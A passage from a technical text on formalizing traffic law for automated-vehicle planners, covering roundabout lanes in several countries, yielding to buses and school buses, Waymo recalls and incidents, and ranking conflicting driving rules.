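| Portugal | Outer lane | Inner lane until past the previous exit | Same as straight on | Law |
| Spain | Outer lane | Inner lane until past the previous exit | Same as straight on | Recommendation |

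A car that stays in the outer lane to go straight on follows the German advice but breaks Portuguese law. But Portugal lets lorries, vehicles with trailers and bicycles use the outer lane all the way round.

Where the law allows either lane, the planner has to compare the two. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025), a survey, describes the outer lane as generally safer for the middle exit and the inner lane as shorter. A second survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), adds that other drivers in the roundabout may change lanes without signalling.

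If the lane centres are 4.5 metres apart, driving a half circle in the inner lane instead of the outer one saves π × 4.5, or about 14 metres. At 30 kilometres per hour that is 1.7 seconds, which hardly justifies crossing the outer lane to leave. For a right turn in Britain, the inner lane also keeps the car out of the way of others entering and leaving.

### Three layouts in the lane graph

The car has no lane to choose in a single-lane roundabout, which needs one chain of links round the ring, with a link in and a link out at each arm.

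A concentric two-lane roundabout has an inner ring and an outer ring, and the outer ring links to every exit. A car on the inner ring can leave by moving to the outer ring between arms or, where the exit's shape allows it, by crossing the outer lane directly into the exit. The map's lane graph needs a sideways link for the first and a direct link for the second, each with a yield condition. If the map contains only the sideways link, the planner will treat the exit as unreachable whenever the car has no time to change lanes first.

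The lanes may also be unmarked. German design guidance calls for no lane markings on two-lane rings, although many have them. Germany's road traffic regulations (StVO), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, define a lane as the part of the road that a vehicle with more than two wheels needs to drive unhindered, so an unmarked ring can still legally have two lanes. Mapmakers have to draw these lanes based on the width of the road.

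A turbo roundabout, popular in the Netherlands, removes the need to change lanes inside the ring. Drivers must choose a lane before the entry line. New lanes begin at the inner edge of the ring, and each lane leads outwards to its exits. A similar layout in Hong Kong is called a spiral roundabout. The lane graph has no links between neighbouring lanes in the ring, so the entry lane determines the possible exits. A car that enters in the wrong lane must take one of that lane's exits and find a new route.

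Wachsmann reports that turbo roundabouts are about as safe as single-lane ones, while concentric two-lane roundabouts tend to be less safe. A second lane doubles the number of points where paths join or part, and adds points where paths cross. If every driver obeyed the Portuguese rule and no exempt vehicles were present, the total would fall to four. But more cars would then use the inner lane and have to move back to the outer lane to leave. In an example with 2,000 vehicles an hour, the number making that move between two arms rises from 120 to 280 an hour. The Portuguese pattern had 20 to 28 per cent less capacity than the German one in his simulations, and he recommends neither as a fixed rule.

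### What drivers did on a Bavarian ring

Wachsmann also filmed a four-arm roundabout near Bad Aibling from a drone on a November morning in 2023. The roundabout has an outer diameter of 69 metres and an unmarked ring 9 metres wide. He traced the vehicles in the three busiest recordings, about 16 minutes in all.

Both conventions put left-turning cars in the left approach lane and then the inner lane. In some traffic streams, up to 57 per cent of these cars used the right lane and stayed in the outer lane. The share of straight-on traffic in the right lane ranged from 41 to 87 per cent, and all right-turning drivers used the right lane. The data cover 16 minutes at one roundabout, so they cannot give a national average, and German law did not require the drivers to follow the recommendations. They are still enough evidence against using a car's lane to predict its exit.

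Drivers mostly kept to their lane despite the lack of lane markings. Those in the inner lane usually drove directly from it into the exit. A driving system trained or tested only on cars that move to the outer lane first would therefore misread much of this traffic.

### Who gives way when an inner-lane car leaves

A car that crosses the other lane has to give way, as in an ordinary lane change, because the driver in the outer lane is staying in lane. In Wachsmann's recordings, drivers leaving from the inner lane usually slowed for drivers in the outer lane, and a few failed to yield.

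Written like the entry rule, the duty is:

```
G( leaves_from_inner_lane(ego, exit) and on_outer_lane(other)
   and can_reach(other, exit)
   ⇒  G not_disturb(ego, other)  or  not on_outer_lane(ego) )
```

If the automated car leaves at 20 kilometres per hour and has to travel 15 metres to get its whole length through the outer lane, it needs 2.7 seconds. With a one-second margin, a car continuing round the ring at 30 kilometres per hour has to be at least 31 metres back. On the Bavarian ring the previous arm is only about 50 metres back, so that car may have entered just seconds earlier. Wachsmann shows a conflict of this kind. If both cars take the same exit, the automated car also has to leave the other car enough following distance.

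In Portugal, lorries, vehicles with trailers and bicycles may stay in the outer lane, but if they do, they must let other road users reach the exits. An automated lorry there needs a separate rule for this, and an automated car should not count on a lorry driver to obey it.

Some road users stay in the outer lane even when they are not taking the next exit. In Britain, the current Rule 186 allows cyclists and horse riders to keep left when going further round, and drivers should not cut across them. The Hong Kong Transport Department gives cyclists similar advice, warns them about vehicles cutting across to leave, and tells them to stop, if in doubt, before crossing an entrance or exit. For an automated car, a cyclist's position in the outer lane just before an exit is therefore poor evidence that the cyclist will leave. If the car has just overtaken that cyclist, it should stay behind the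 next one or drop back, because turning out in front of a cyclist creates the same right-hook conflict as at an ordinary junction (a left hook in Britain).

Long vehicles may need to straddle lanes on the approach or on the roundabout (Highway Code, Rule 187), and articulated lorries at Bad Aibling often used the full width of the ring. The planner can treat such a lorry as occupying both lanes and stay behind it.

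### Signals with a time and a place

Germany's StVO bans indicating on entry where the yield and roundabout signs stand together. It requires drivers to signal in good time before leaving but doesn't specify where the signal should start. Under Rule 186 of the British Highway Code, drivers signal left after passing the exit before the one they want. Queensland asks drivers to signal left before leaving "if practical", which is a sensible qualification because the next exit on a small roundabout may be only three or four seconds away.

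```
Germany, entering:  G( entering(ego) and both_signs(entry) ⇒ not indicator(ego) )

Britain, leaving:   G( leaves_at(ego, exit)
                       ⇒ left_indicator(ego) S passes(ego, previous_exit) )
```

The second formula requires the indicator to have stayed on since the car passed the previous exit. A rule checker should allow about a second for it to come on. First exits need a separate rule because the left signal for them starts on the approach.

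Signalling too early is worse than signalling slightly late, because a driver waiting to enter at the previous exit may think the car is leaving there and pull out in front of it.

A lane change can cause the same misunderstanding. The StVO also requires a signal for every lane change, and in Germany a car moving to an outer lane uses its right indicator, as it does when leaving. If it moves out before the exit preceding its own, other drivers can't tell whether it is changing lanes or leaving. If it waits until it has passed that exit, one signal covers both movements.

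### A route to the third exit

CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) lists the city's many roundabouts among the challenges for the new service. A car in Britain may need to turn right, taking the third exit, at a concentric two-lane roundabout with four arms and no lane arrows.

| Place | What the car does | Condition to check |
|---|---|---|
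| Approach | Takes the right-hand lane, indicates right | No sign or marking assigns this exit to another lane |
| Entry line | Crosses the outer lane and joins the inner one | It will not disturb a vehicle in either lane |
| First exit | Stays in the inner lane | The inner lane still leads to the third exit |
| Just past the second exit | Changes to the left indicator | The car has passed this exit |
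| Between the second and third exits | Slows and looks for room outside | Nobody in the outer lane, or entering it, would have to brake or swerve |
| Third exit | Crosses the outer lane and leaves | The exit road has room and the pedestrian crossing is clear |
| No room at the third exit | Stays in the inner lane | The lap limit allows another circuit |

The fifth row is difficult because the car has too little time to change lanes. On a ring with the Bavarian dimensions, the inner lane measures about 44 metres from one arm to the next, which the car covers in 5.2 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour and 7.8 seconds at 20. The lane-change example for ordinary streets allowed eight seconds, three to find a gap and five to move over. The lack of time may be why the Bavarian drivers went straight from the inner lane to the exit, and it is a good reason to include that link in the graph.

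The car has to check the pedestrian crossing before it leaves the inner lane. If it stops halfway out for a pedestrian, its rear may block the outer lane. Where there is room for only one car before the crossing, as on Swiss roundabouts, a second car behind it would have to stop across the ring.

### Missing the exit

When the outer lane is full, another lap is usually the lawful choice. Forcing a way across the outer lane would break the duty to give way, and the German roundabout sign forbids stopping on the ring. Rule 186 covers going full circle, and the car is already in the correct lane for it, so it only needs to turn its right indicator back on. One lap of the Bavarian inner lane is 174 metres, or 21 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour.

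A car that misses its exit in the outer lane has less reason to go around again, because cars leaving from the inner lane may cross its path at every arm. Taking the next exit and finding another route is often better.

The number of laps needs a limit, because a route search started inside the roundabout will usually choose the same exit again after each miss, as it can after a missed turn.

A simple calculation helps set the limit on extra laps. Suppose that traffic makes a car miss its exit one time in ten, and that on one visit in a hundred something permanent, such as a closed road or a map error, keeps it from leaving there. The probability of a permanent cause is then about 9 per cent after one miss, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. With these figures, the car should give up after one extra lap, or two at most. The planner then removes that exit from the graph for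 the rest of the trip and takes the first exit it can safely reach.

In December 2024 a bystander filmed a Waymo car repeatedly circling a roundabout in a residential area. It is unclear how long this lasted, according to electrive's *Waymo robotaxi caught endlessly circling a roundabout* (2024). The reported figure of 37 laps is therefore doubtful, and The Driven's *Waymo robotaxi gets stuck endlessly circling roundabout* (2024) attributes it only to "some reports". Waymo confirmed that nobody was on board and that it had fixed the problem with a software update.

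In the same month, a Waymo in Arizona drove in circles with Mike Johns, a passenger on his way to catch a flight. Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) places the incident in a parking lot, while ABC30's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) describes a roundabout inside a parking lot. Waymo put the delay at about five minutes and said it had since fixed the software glitch. In the video in Fox LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles*, a support agent tells Johns that she has been notified of a possible "routing issue". So Waymo's systems had detected a problem while the car was still circling, but the agent seemed to struggle to stop it, and an automatic lap limit would not have depended on her.

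A limit on loops inside each car can still miss repeated loops by many cars. *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Good Morning America, 2026) reports that in May 2026 residents complained about empty Waymos circling their dead-end streets, and one resident estimated that 50 had come through in an hour. Waymo told WSB-TV (2026) that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". If each of those cars looped only once, none would have reached its own limit, so an operator also has to count visits to the same place across the whole fleet.

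## Letting a bus pull out from its stop

Under many traffic codes, drivers must wait for a bus that is pulling out from a stop into their lane. In contrast, a car that leaves a roundabout from the inner lane has to give way to traffic in the lane it crosses.

### Why buses get an exception

The *Convention on Road Traffic* normally places the responsibility on the driver who pulls out from the side of the road, in the same article that governs lane changes. Washington State has a similar rule for cars but makes an exception for buses. Doug Dahl, a manager at the Washington Traffic Safety Commission, explained in The Northern Light that the exception exists because a bus joins the traffic all day, while a car does so once at the start of a trip. A bus route that Dahl looked up at random had 35 stops in 35 minutes.

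In the roundabout example, a driver who needed an eight-second gap in traffic of 900 vehicles an hour waited about 18 seconds on average. A bus that waited that long at each of 35 stops would lose about ten minutes on a 35-minute route. The real delay would be lower, because traffic lights create gaps, some drivers let buses in, and at some stops the bus never leaves its lane.

Dahl says that yielding to buses keeps them on schedule and helps prevent crashes, but he gives no measurements for either effect. The claim about schedules is easier to accept, since any wait the rule removes saves the bus time. The rule could prevent crashes or cause them, because it spares buses some difficult merges but also makes cars brake where the drivers behind them may not expect it.

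That risk grows with speed. *Driving theory questions*, from the Swedish learner-driver site Körkortonline.se, also justifies the rule by the need to keep to timetables, but warns that braking from 90 km/h on country roads to let buses out would be dangerous. This fits the treaty's recommendation, which covers only built-up areas. Where a country or state has no such rule, the bus has to wait for a gap like any other vehicle.

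### Six versions of the rule

| Place | Vehicles covered | Where | Signal | Who must let them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Buses on regular routes, school buses | Marked stops | None specified | Other vehicles, which wait if necessary |
| Sweden | Buses | Stops on roads with a limit of 50 km/h or less | The bus driver indicates the intention to leave | Approaching drivers, but only those in the right-hand lane |
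| Great Britain | Buses, coaches, trams | Anywhere, especially at stops | Not essential | Drivers who can do so safely (advice) |
| Washington | Transit vehicles | Wherever they re-enter traffic | Required | Drivers going the same way |
| Oregon | Buses run by a city, county or transit district | After a stop for passengers | Turn signal, plus a flashing yield sign on the back | Drivers coming from behind in the lane the bus wants to enter |
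| Florida | Publicly owned transit buses | Designated pullout bays | Required | Drivers going the same way |

The German rule is section 20(5) of the road traffic regulations (StVO), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. ikorkort.nu's *Common theory questions* explains the Swedish speed and lane limits. The British rule is Rule 223 in The Highway Code's *Road users requiring extra care*. The American rules come from the Revised Code of Washington's *Transit vehicles*, Florida Statutes' *Duty to yield to public transit vehicles* (2023) and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2630* (2013), which amended section 811.167 of the state's statutes.

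These differences can reverse who has priority. On Swedish roads with a speed limit above 50 km/h, the bus driver has to give way. In Norway the cutoff is 60 km/h in built-up areas, according to Eteo Car's driving-theory page *Bus at a stop*. A car with the Norwegian setting would therefore brake on a 60 km/h road in Sweden for a bus whose driver was waiting for it to pass. In Florida, a bus leaving an ordinary kerbside stop has no priority under this section of the law, and in Oregon a bus without the yield sign has none either.

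British buses have no right of way when pulling out from a stop. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* says that its rules do not give anyone the right of way and only advise when to give way to others.

The three American laws still require bus drivers to drive with due regard for everyone's safety. Under section 66 of the Swedish traffic ordinance, Svensk författningssamling's *SFS 1998:1276* (1998), a driver who has signalled must still make sure that the manoeuvre will cause no danger or unnecessary obstruction. An automated bus would therefore have to signal and check for a car that cannot stop before moving out.

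### One rule with local settings

The template from the section on formalization turns the table into a single rule:

```
G( covered(bus) and covered(stop) and leaving(bus)
   and speed_limit ≤ v_max and in_lane_bus_will_enter(ego)
   and behind(ego, bus) and could_stop_when_signal_began(ego, bus)
   ⇒  X behind(ego, bus) )
```

If all the conditions hold and the car is behind the bus now, it must still be behind the bus at the next snapshot. The predicate "leaving" becomes true when the bus gives the signal that local law requires, and false when the whole bus is in the lane or its driver cancels the signal. "v_max" is 50 km/h for Sweden, but the programmer can omit the speed condition for Germany.

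When the bus starts signalling, the rule has to test whether the car can stop in time. If it tested this continuously, a car could keep going until it was too close to stop and would then have no duty to yield.

Austria requires drivers in built-up areas to let buses leave marked stops unhindered. JUSLINE's *LVwG 30.17-1621/2020* (2021) summarises a January 2021 ruling by a regional administrative court that this binds only vehicles following the bus, and that a vehicle level with the bus is no longer following it. The case concerned a bus about 13 metres long at a stop with its own lane. The summary doesn't specify how far alongside the bus a car must be to count as level. A strict but simple choice is to end the duty once the car's front passes the rear corner of the bus.

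The settings also differ in how an automated car can check them:

| Setting | What the cameras can show | What needs a map or another record |
|---|---|---|
| Bus type | Size, shape, route number | Who owns or runs the bus |
| Stop type | The stop's sign, unless the bus hides it | Marked stops and pullout bays |
| Signal | The turn signal and any yield sign | Nothing |
| Lane | Lane markings | Which lane the bus will enter |
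| Speed limit | Signs the car passes | The limit on this stretch, and whether it is in a built-up area |
| End of the duty | Position of the bus relative to the car | Nothing |

Ownership is the hardest of these conditions to check. A private coach and a public bus may be the same model, so a car in Florida would need a list of the liveries that public operators use. If the car still can't tell, it should let the bus out on a slow street, where stopping for a private coach would delay it by only a few seconds. On a fast Swedish road, stopping would be a mistake, because the drivers behind have no reason to expect it.

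The yield sign on Oregon's transit buses is easy to recognise up close but not from a distance. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Yield Sign Specifications for Transit Buses* require the triangle to be at least 6¾ inches (17 centimetres) tall. At 70 metres, a triangle of that minimum size is only four or five pixels tall for a camera with 3,840 pixels across a 120-degree view, and the letters of "YIELD" are about one pixel tall. The sign may flash as slowly as once every two seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. A program that judged each image separately would keep switching the duty to yield on and off, so the program should treat the sign as lit until it has been dark for more than two seconds.

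The specification also makes the message hard to see when the sign is unlit, so a car often cannot tell in advance whether a bus has the sign. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Yield Sign Placement for Transit Buses* puts the sign on the back of the bus, preferably near the turn signal. The car can start slowing when it detects the turn signal, then look for the yield sign near it.

### A bus that signals at 70, 40 or 25 metres

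Suppose an automated car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a bus ahead signals that it is leaving its stop. The car needs half a second to detect the signal and start braking. The distance it needs to stop is:

```
distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

gentle braking (2 m/s²):  13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / 4  ≈  55 m
firm braking   (4 m/s²):  13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / 8  ≈  31 m
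```

Each extra half second of delay adds 7 metres. If the program waits for a second flash to confirm that the turn signal is on, the delay may be one second, and the distances become about 62 and 38 metres.

Another car is following 15 metres behind the automated car at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The table shows how hard each car has to brake if the automated car stops just behind the bus.

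| Distance to the back of the bus | Braking by the automated car | Braking by the driver behind |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 1.5 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2.9 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | 5.3 m/s² | 7.9 m/s² |

A car 70 metres behind the bus should let it out, and probably won't have to stop. If the bus moves off three seconds after signalling and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the car can slow at 1.5 metres per second squared until both are doing about 15 km/h. The car will then be about 12 metres behind the bus.

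From 40 metres away, a car braking at 2 metres per second squared would still be doing 28 km/h when it reached the back of the bus. Stopping in time takes nearly 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. Neither Article 15 of the treaty nor Rule 223 gives a figure for braking, so it is less clear whether the law expects a car to brake this hard.

The planner can measure the gap to the vehicle behind and let the bus out only if the following driver would not have to brake harder than a set limit. A driver 15 metres back would need to brake at 3.5 metres per second squared, which an attentive driver can manage on a dry road. At 8 metres, the figure rises to 4.8. A limit of 4 metres per second squared would allow the stop in the first case but not in the second. Following drivers have a duty to keep a safe distance and may well be legally at fault in a collision,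 but the planner should still try to prevent one.

At 25 metres, the automated car should keep going. To stop, it would have to brake at 5.3 metres per second squared, and the driver behind would have to brake at 7.9, which is close to the limit of many tyres on a dry road. The automated car reaches the back of the bus after 1.8 seconds and is fully past a 12-metre bus after 3.0 seconds. If the bus moves out before then, the bus driver has neglected the duty of care, but the automated car must still try to avoid a crash. Even with emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop behind the bus only if the bus starts moving within about 0.4 seconds of signalling.

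The Oregon and Washington laws contain no exception for a car that is too close to stop, so a rule checker that applied them literally would record a violation at 25 metres. The Oregon Legislature's code does make this exception for yellow traffic lights. Drivers must stop, but those who cannot do so safely may drive cautiously through. The condition "could_stop_when_signal_began" applies the same principle to buses. It is an engineer's interpretation, and a lawyer should confirm it.

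Slowing down before the bus signals avoids most of this difficulty. At 30 km/h, the car needs about 21.5 metres to stop with gentle braking, so it could comfortably let the bus out even from 25 metres away. Driving the last 50 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes an extra 2.4 seconds, plus a little for slowing down and speeding up again.

### Passengers and parked cars

A lower speed also protects passengers. ikorkort.nu advises drivers to be ready to stop beside any stationary bus, because people may step out from in front of it where drivers can't see them.

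German law sets stricter rules at certain stops, where the local authority requires buses to use their hazard lights. Other drivers may not overtake a bus that is approaching a marked stop with these lights on. Once the bus has stopped, they may pass only at walking pace, and this also applies to oncoming traffic on the same carriageway. A car at walking pace can stop within about two metres, so it can easily let the bus out.

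However, hazard lights can look like a turn signal to a camera. They flash on both sides of the bus, so if a parked car hides the right-hand light, only the left one is visible. If the program mistakes the hazard lights for a turn signal, the car waits behind a bus that isn't leaving. If it makes the opposite mistake, the car may try to creep past a bus that is pulling out. When only one light is visible, the car should allow for both possibilities and stay behind the bus until the situation is clear.

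Automated cars can also obstruct buses by stopping in their lane. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, was stopped partly in the right-hand lane with its hazard lights on to drop off a passenger. A city bus moved left to pass it and the two vehicles collided, according to a federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The report records property damage and no injuries. A rule against blocking a bus's lane might have prevented the collision, though a rule about buses leaving stops would not have.

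### School buses with red lights

Drivers have a different duty around American school buses. When a school bus stops to load or unload children, its driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus. Other drivers must stop and stay stopped.

| | City bus leaving its stop | School bus with red lights |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | Signal to leave | Red lights or stop arm |
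| What the car must do | Stay behind the bus | Stop and remain stopped |
| Oncoming traffic | No duty | Must also stop, at least on an undivided road |
| What ends the duty | The bus has joined the lane | The lights are off and the arm is in |
| Oregon's offence class | D | A |

Oregon's traffic violation classes run from A, the most serious, to D. FlawFinder's *Failure to stop for bus safety lights*, a copy of the statute, states that drivers need not stop for a bus on a different roadway. In Germany, by contrast, drivers may pass a school bus at walking pace when its hazard lights are on, and section 20(5) lets it pull out like any other bus.

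Waymo's 2025 recall shows what can happen when a system confuses the duty to let a bus go with the duty to remain stopped for one. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, but the software wrongly classified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and they drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

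NHTSA opened an investigation after an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo coming from a side street stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along the bus's left side past the stop arm.

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and reported no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo also refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

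The features that caused the problem had been in the software before August without producing this behaviour. It appeared only when another part of the system, the prediction method, changed. A simple rule for remaining stopped can avoid that dependence:

```
G( stopped_for(ego, bus) and (red_lights(bus) or stop_arm_out(bus))
   ⇒  X stopped_for(ego, bus) )
```

The school bus rule depends only on the bus's lights and stop arm, so a new prediction model can't let the car proceed when it must stop. The planner should also check this rule before the one for letting buses pull out, though ranking the car's duties in general is a larger problem.

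Such a rule still depends on detecting the lights correctly. On 12 January 2026, after the recall, a Waymo in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus. To prevent this kind of error, the car could be designed not to move on a remote worker's answer alone while its cameras still detect a stop arm. A false detection might then leave it blocking the road until someone could check the video more carefully.

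Another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The query will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

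This shows that the update did not stop the cars from passing school buses, though it may have made violations less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, so the period after the update is probably much longer, and a lower rate could still produce more incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and report it.

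## Deciding when duties conflict or another driver ignores them

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because their software gave the duty not to block a bus priority over the duty to stay stopped for one. Traffic law resolves many such conflicts by stating which instruction takes priority, but where it doesn't, engineers have to rank the duties themselves.

### Which instruction counts

Germany's StVO sets out the order of authority in a few short provisions, and the *Convention on Road Traffic* uses the same order.

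| Instruction | What it overrides | StVO |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer's signal | All other instructions and rules | Section 36(1) |
| Traffic light | Priority rules and priority signs | Section 37(1) |
| Sign or marking | General traffic rules | Section 39(2) |
| General rule, such as right before left | Nothing | Section 8(1) |

It is tempting to program this as one list in which the highest instruction present wins. But a traffic light outranks only the rules about who goes first. A green light cancels the yield sign beside it, but not the arrow on the road that allows only left turns. The program therefore needs two lists:

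```
who goes first:    officer > working traffic light > priority sign > general rule
where one may go:  officer > signs and markings > general rule
```

Temporary yellow markings also cancel white ones in Germany, so the second list needs a rule for roadworks.

The German intersection formulas already contain part of the first list, since "right before left" applies only where no traffic light is operating. They leave out police officers, so a monitor using them would report a violation whenever an officer waved a car through a red light. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke distinguish a rule exception, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where someone breaks a rule that applies. A car that obeys the officer falls under an exception.

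Under section 36(1), an officer's signal does not remove the driver's duty of care. If an officer waves the car on while a child is crossing in front of it, the car has to wait.

### When the officer disappears from view

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where a person directs traffic. The junction recall followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but the officer was then "temporarily obstructed", presumably hidden from the car's sensors.

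A Chinese news report on the regulator's notice, 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), describes the defect more exactly. A car that had stopped for an officer's hand signal might not stay stopped and could enter the junction without permission. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with software older than 17 September 2026. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, so the corrected software probably took about seven weeks to reach the whole fleet.

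Waymo's statement, quoted in Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, does not explain what went wrong in the software. One simple mistake would produce the same behaviour. Suppose an engineer writes the duty like this:

```
G( officer_signals_stop(ego) ⇒ not enters_intersection(ego) )
```

The duty then lasts only while the car can see the signal. If a passing lorry hides the officer for two seconds, the car starts to move. Accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared, it is three metres past its starting point by the time the officer reappears. The operator S ("since") gives the rule a memory:

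```
held(ego) = not released(ego)  S  officer_signals_stop(ego)

G( held(ego) ⇒ not enters_intersection(ego) )
```

The car is held if an officer has stopped it and nobody has released it since. Similarly, under section 36(2) of the German StVO, the signal to stop remains in force while the officer keeps waving in the same direction or holds the same posture.

The formula still needs a definition of "released". An officer waving the car on clearly counts. But if nothing else counted, the car would wait forever if the officer left while a bus blocked its view. The car could also count as released once it has seen the whole junction without an officer for, say, 20 seconds while the lights are working, or it could ask a remote worker. The engineer would have to choose the number of seconds, since no traffic code gives one.

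In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what happens if the person directing traffic is not a police officer and waves the car through a red light. Wrongly entering the junction is much worse than waiting unnecessarily. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should go only when it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the person has authority. By the same ratio, it should stop for a raised hand even if the person is only slightly likely to be an officer.

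Police can also direct traffic without hand signals. In a rolling roadblock, patrol cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across a freeway to hold everyone back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a Waymo in California that tried to overtake one and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A system that looks only for officers on foot would miss this instruction, so the predicate for an officer's signal has to include police vehicles controlling the lanes.

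### Ranking the rules

The order of authority cannot settle a conflict between two duties that both apply. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks to handle such conflicts. A rulebook is a set of ranked rules. Each rule has a measure of how badly a planned path breaks it, such as the number of seconds spent over a solid line. A path that obeys the rule scores zero.

The car then uses the ranking to choose between paths. Path A is at least as good as path B if, for every rule that A breaks more severely than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that B breaks more severely than A. A car may therefore cross a line to avoid an obstacle, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule on lane markings. Manas and colleagues give this as an example of choosing the lesser evil.

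The ranking may be partial, so the engineer can leave some rules unranked against each other where neither the law nor common sense gives an order. The rulebook may then return several paths instead of one. Manas and colleagues describe a later version by Xiao and colleagues in which every rule ranks above, below or level with every other.

Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give an example ranking in which keeping clear of pedestrians comes before staying in the lane, which comes before obeying the speed limit. They also found no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow such rankings. Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which covers driverless vehicles, gives the highest priority to protecting human life when the car cannot avoid causing some harm.

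Setting the wrong priorities can be dangerous. In a July 2026 filing about cars that entered freeway construction zones at speed, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed two possible causes. One was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The other was failing to recognise the construction zone, which changing the priorities would not fix.

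Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to make its cars enter closed lanes less often, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off freeways.

### Strict order or weighted penalties

Many planners weight the rules instead of ranking them. Each broken rule adds a penalty, and the planner picks the path with the lowest total. Manas and colleagues describe this as the usual way to handle soft rules, which a driver may break under certain conditions. The method is easy to compute and lets a planner give up a little comfort to save a little time.

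Many small gains can together outweigh one serious breach. Suppose a planner assigns 60 penalty points for making a cyclist on a roundabout brake hard, and one point for every second it delays a vehicle. The next safe gap is eight seconds away. If six cars are queuing behind the automated car, waiting adds 7 × 8 = 56 points, so the car waits. If a seventh car joins the queue, waiting adds 64 points and the car pulls out in front of the cyclist.

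Raising the penalty to 1,000 points doesn't solve the problem, because planners usually multiply a penalty by the probability of the event. If the planner estimates a 5 per cent chance that the cyclist will have to brake hard, the expected penalty is only 50 points, and the car pulls out with either queue.

Under a strict order, the planner compares paths on the highest-ranked rule first and looks at the next rule only if they tie. If cyclist safety ranks above delay, the planner will not endanger a cyclist to avoid a queue, however long. But even a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. The planner would wait ten minutes rather than overlap a solid line by two centimetres, even if the two centimetres were a measurement error. Rounding each measure to fixed steps, such as 20 centimetres, prevents most of these choices.

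A more serious problem is that every path through traffic has some chance of a collision, and standing still in a safe place usually has the lowest, so a planner that strictly minimises that chance would never set off. The engineer therefore has to choose a level of risk to treat as zero. This trades safety against progress, as a weight does, but the trade is explicit and does not change with the length of the queue.

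Combining the two methods is often reasonable. The engineer can group rules of similar importance into classes, add up the penalties within each class, and keep a strict order between classes.

### A broken-down lorry in the turn lane

Suppose a car in Germany has to turn left, but a lorry has broken down a few metres into the short left-turn lane. The car has stopped behind it. The car's rear sticks out into the straight-on lane, and its front is already beside the solid line between the two lanes. The car can wait for the tow truck, turn left from the straight-on lane against the arrow, or drive straight on and take another route.

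Driving on was the better choice for a car that had missed its lane in free traffic, but here the car has to cross the solid line first. Assume these scores:

| Measure | Wait | Turn from the next lane | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movements against the arrow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossings of the solid line | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total delay to other vehicles | 400 s | 80 s | 20 s |
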